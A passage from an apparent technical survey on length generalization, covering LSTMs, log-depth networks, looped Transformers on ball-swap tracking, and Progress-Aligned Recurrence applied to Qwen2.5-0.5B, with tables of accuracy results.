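where $\alpha_t$ is the forget gate. Both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are between 0 and 1 in the usual version, so the product is never negative. The layer can let a stored value fade but cannot reverse its sign.

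The LSTM clearly failed on only one small task, the cycle of five positions, where the simple RNN was perfect. LSTMs trained by He and Wu failed on the same task, perhaps because the networks counted net moves.

In the last task of the table, only the first four symbols determine the answer. The LSTM scored 97.3%, although it had to retain these symbols for up to 496 further steps and had trained on strings of at most 40 tokens. An LSTM can therefore learn from short strings to keep a few early tokens for a long time. Reversal is different because the number of tokens to keep grows with the length of the string.

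The log-depth network combines neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single vector is left. Eight tokens take three rounds and 500 take nine, whereas an ordinary recurrent network would take 500 steps to read 500 tokens. All rounds use the same weights. The design encourages the combining operation to give nearly the same result however the tokens are grouped, so that $(a \circ b) \circ c$ is close to $a \circ (b \circ c)$. The tree then gives nearly the same result as applying the operation from left to right.

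Its remaining errors came from training on short strings. On the bracket tasks, many combinations of partial results are common in strings of 500 tokens but rare in strings of up to 40, so training contained too few of them, as it did with small gaps in the sorting experiment. When Pert and colleagues trained on strings of up to 60 tokens, accuracy for brackets up to six deep rose from 98.5% to 100%. For 8 and 12 levels, training on strings of up to 100 tokens raised accuracy to at least 99.9%.

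A network that compresses its whole input into one fixed-size vector still faces the memory limit for reversal, and Pert and colleagues tested only tasks with a single answer symbol. On nested list expressions, which are not finite-state tasks, every network they tried became less accurate when inputs were longer than those in training.

### Recurrence in depth

A Transformer can also be recurrent in depth, like the neural insertion sort. Such a looped Transformer can do more computation on longer inputs without extra weights. Jung and colleagues used the update

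$$H_k = F_\theta(H_{k-1} + E(x))$$

where $H_k$ contains the vectors of all tokens after pass $k$, $E(x)$ is the embedded input and $F_\theta$ is the shared block of layers. Their task was to follow five coloured balls through a series of swaps, with one token for each swap. The network made as many passes as there were swaps and received only the final arrangement as its training target.

All the networks in the table below learned to follow 2 to 10 swaps, the range used in training. The table gives the share of longer inputs for which they placed all five balls correctly, averaged over three seeds:

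| Network | Position signal | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven separate layers, no loop | none | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| One looped layer | none | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| One looped layer | absolute, sinusoidal | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| One looped layer | repeats every 2 swaps | 87.1% | 3.9% |
| Six looped layers | none | 97.5% | 19.3% |
| Six looped layers | repeats every 2 swaps | 99.0% | 27.3% |
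| Six looped layers | repeats every 5 swaps | 49.5% | 2.9% |

The loop clearly helped, since the network with seven separate layers did about the same amount of computation in training. Absolute positions removed most of the benefit. A repeating signal did much less harm, presumably because it has no new values on a long input. But a signal that repeated every five swaps was still worse than no signal, so new values cannot be the only problem.

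The input format for swaps also mattered. When Jung and colleagues wrote each swap as a short sentence of several tokens, the looped layer could not learn the task without a position signal. With absolute positions, it learned the trained range perfectly but solved only 0.3% of inputs with 11 to 19 swaps.

Even the best networks had near-zero accuracy at 40 to 80 swaps. Extra passes helped only a little. In one network with two looped layers, 25% more passes than swaps raised accuracy at 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but three times as many passes gave 24.4%. Five balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so this too is a finite-state task.

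The target that Jung and colleagues used, the final arrangement, does not determine what each pass should accomplish. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, supply that information in a method called Progress-Aligned Recurrence. They took a language model with half a billion parameters and 24 layers, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and looped its middle eight layers. The training loss for a problem with $d$ moves is

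$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k} \text{CE}\big(Q(s_k),\, z_{\min(k,d)}\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the internal state after pass $k$, $Q(s_k)$ is the answer that the last eight layers produce from it, $z_k$ is the correct answer after the first $k$ moves, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first pass thus learns to give the answer after one move, the second after two, and so on. After each pass, the method rescales every token's vector to the size it had after the first pass. Otherwise the vectors could gradually grow or shrink over hundreds of passes, which is one way a network can reach states that did not occur in training.

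Wang and colleagues trained this model on at most 32 swaps among five boxes. With 512 swaps, it gave the contents of all five boxes correctly in 95.5% of cases, averaged over six seeds. The best earlier looped model averaged 55.7%. In a smaller experiment, they trained on at most 16 moves, tested on 256 and asked about only one box, so that guessing would score 20%. The experiment shows that both parts of the method are necessary:

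| Training target | Vectors rescaled | Accuracy at 256 moves, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer after every pass | yes | 21%, 21% |
| Final answer after the last pass | no | 15% |
| Final answer after the last pass | yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| Answer after the first $k$ moves | no | 20% |
| Answer after the first $k$ moves | yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |

Training the same language model to write out the full arrangement after every move was no substitute. Its accuracy was perfect at 32 moves but fell to 35.6% at 64 and 0.8% at 256. Hou and colleagues succeeded with written steps, so whether such steps help must depend on their format. One possible difference is that each step on a Turing machine's tape changes only the text near the head, while a model that tracks swaps has to find the next move in an ever longer list.

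This method uses labels for every intermediate answer, so it is similar to training on execution traces. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with only final answers as labels. The first $k$ moves of a problem are themselves a shorter problem, so the model's own answer to that problem can serve as the target for pass $k$. Accuracy at 256 moves reached 85% with this approach.

The looped model has to stop at the right time, because its answers deteriorate within a few passes after the last move. A learned stopping signal worked almost as well as giving the same models the correct number of passes, with 92.9% accuracy at 512 moves compared with 93.2%. Results for larger models were less reliable. For each of the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter models, the best of three seeds reached 100% accuracy at 256 moves, but the averages were 71.7%, 57.8% and 80.7%.

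The method also requires a task that proceeds in a fixed series of steps. Checking whether two nodes in a graph are connected does not proceed this way, because the search spreads in several directions at once. On that task, no version of the training worked beyond 3.5 times the trained length.
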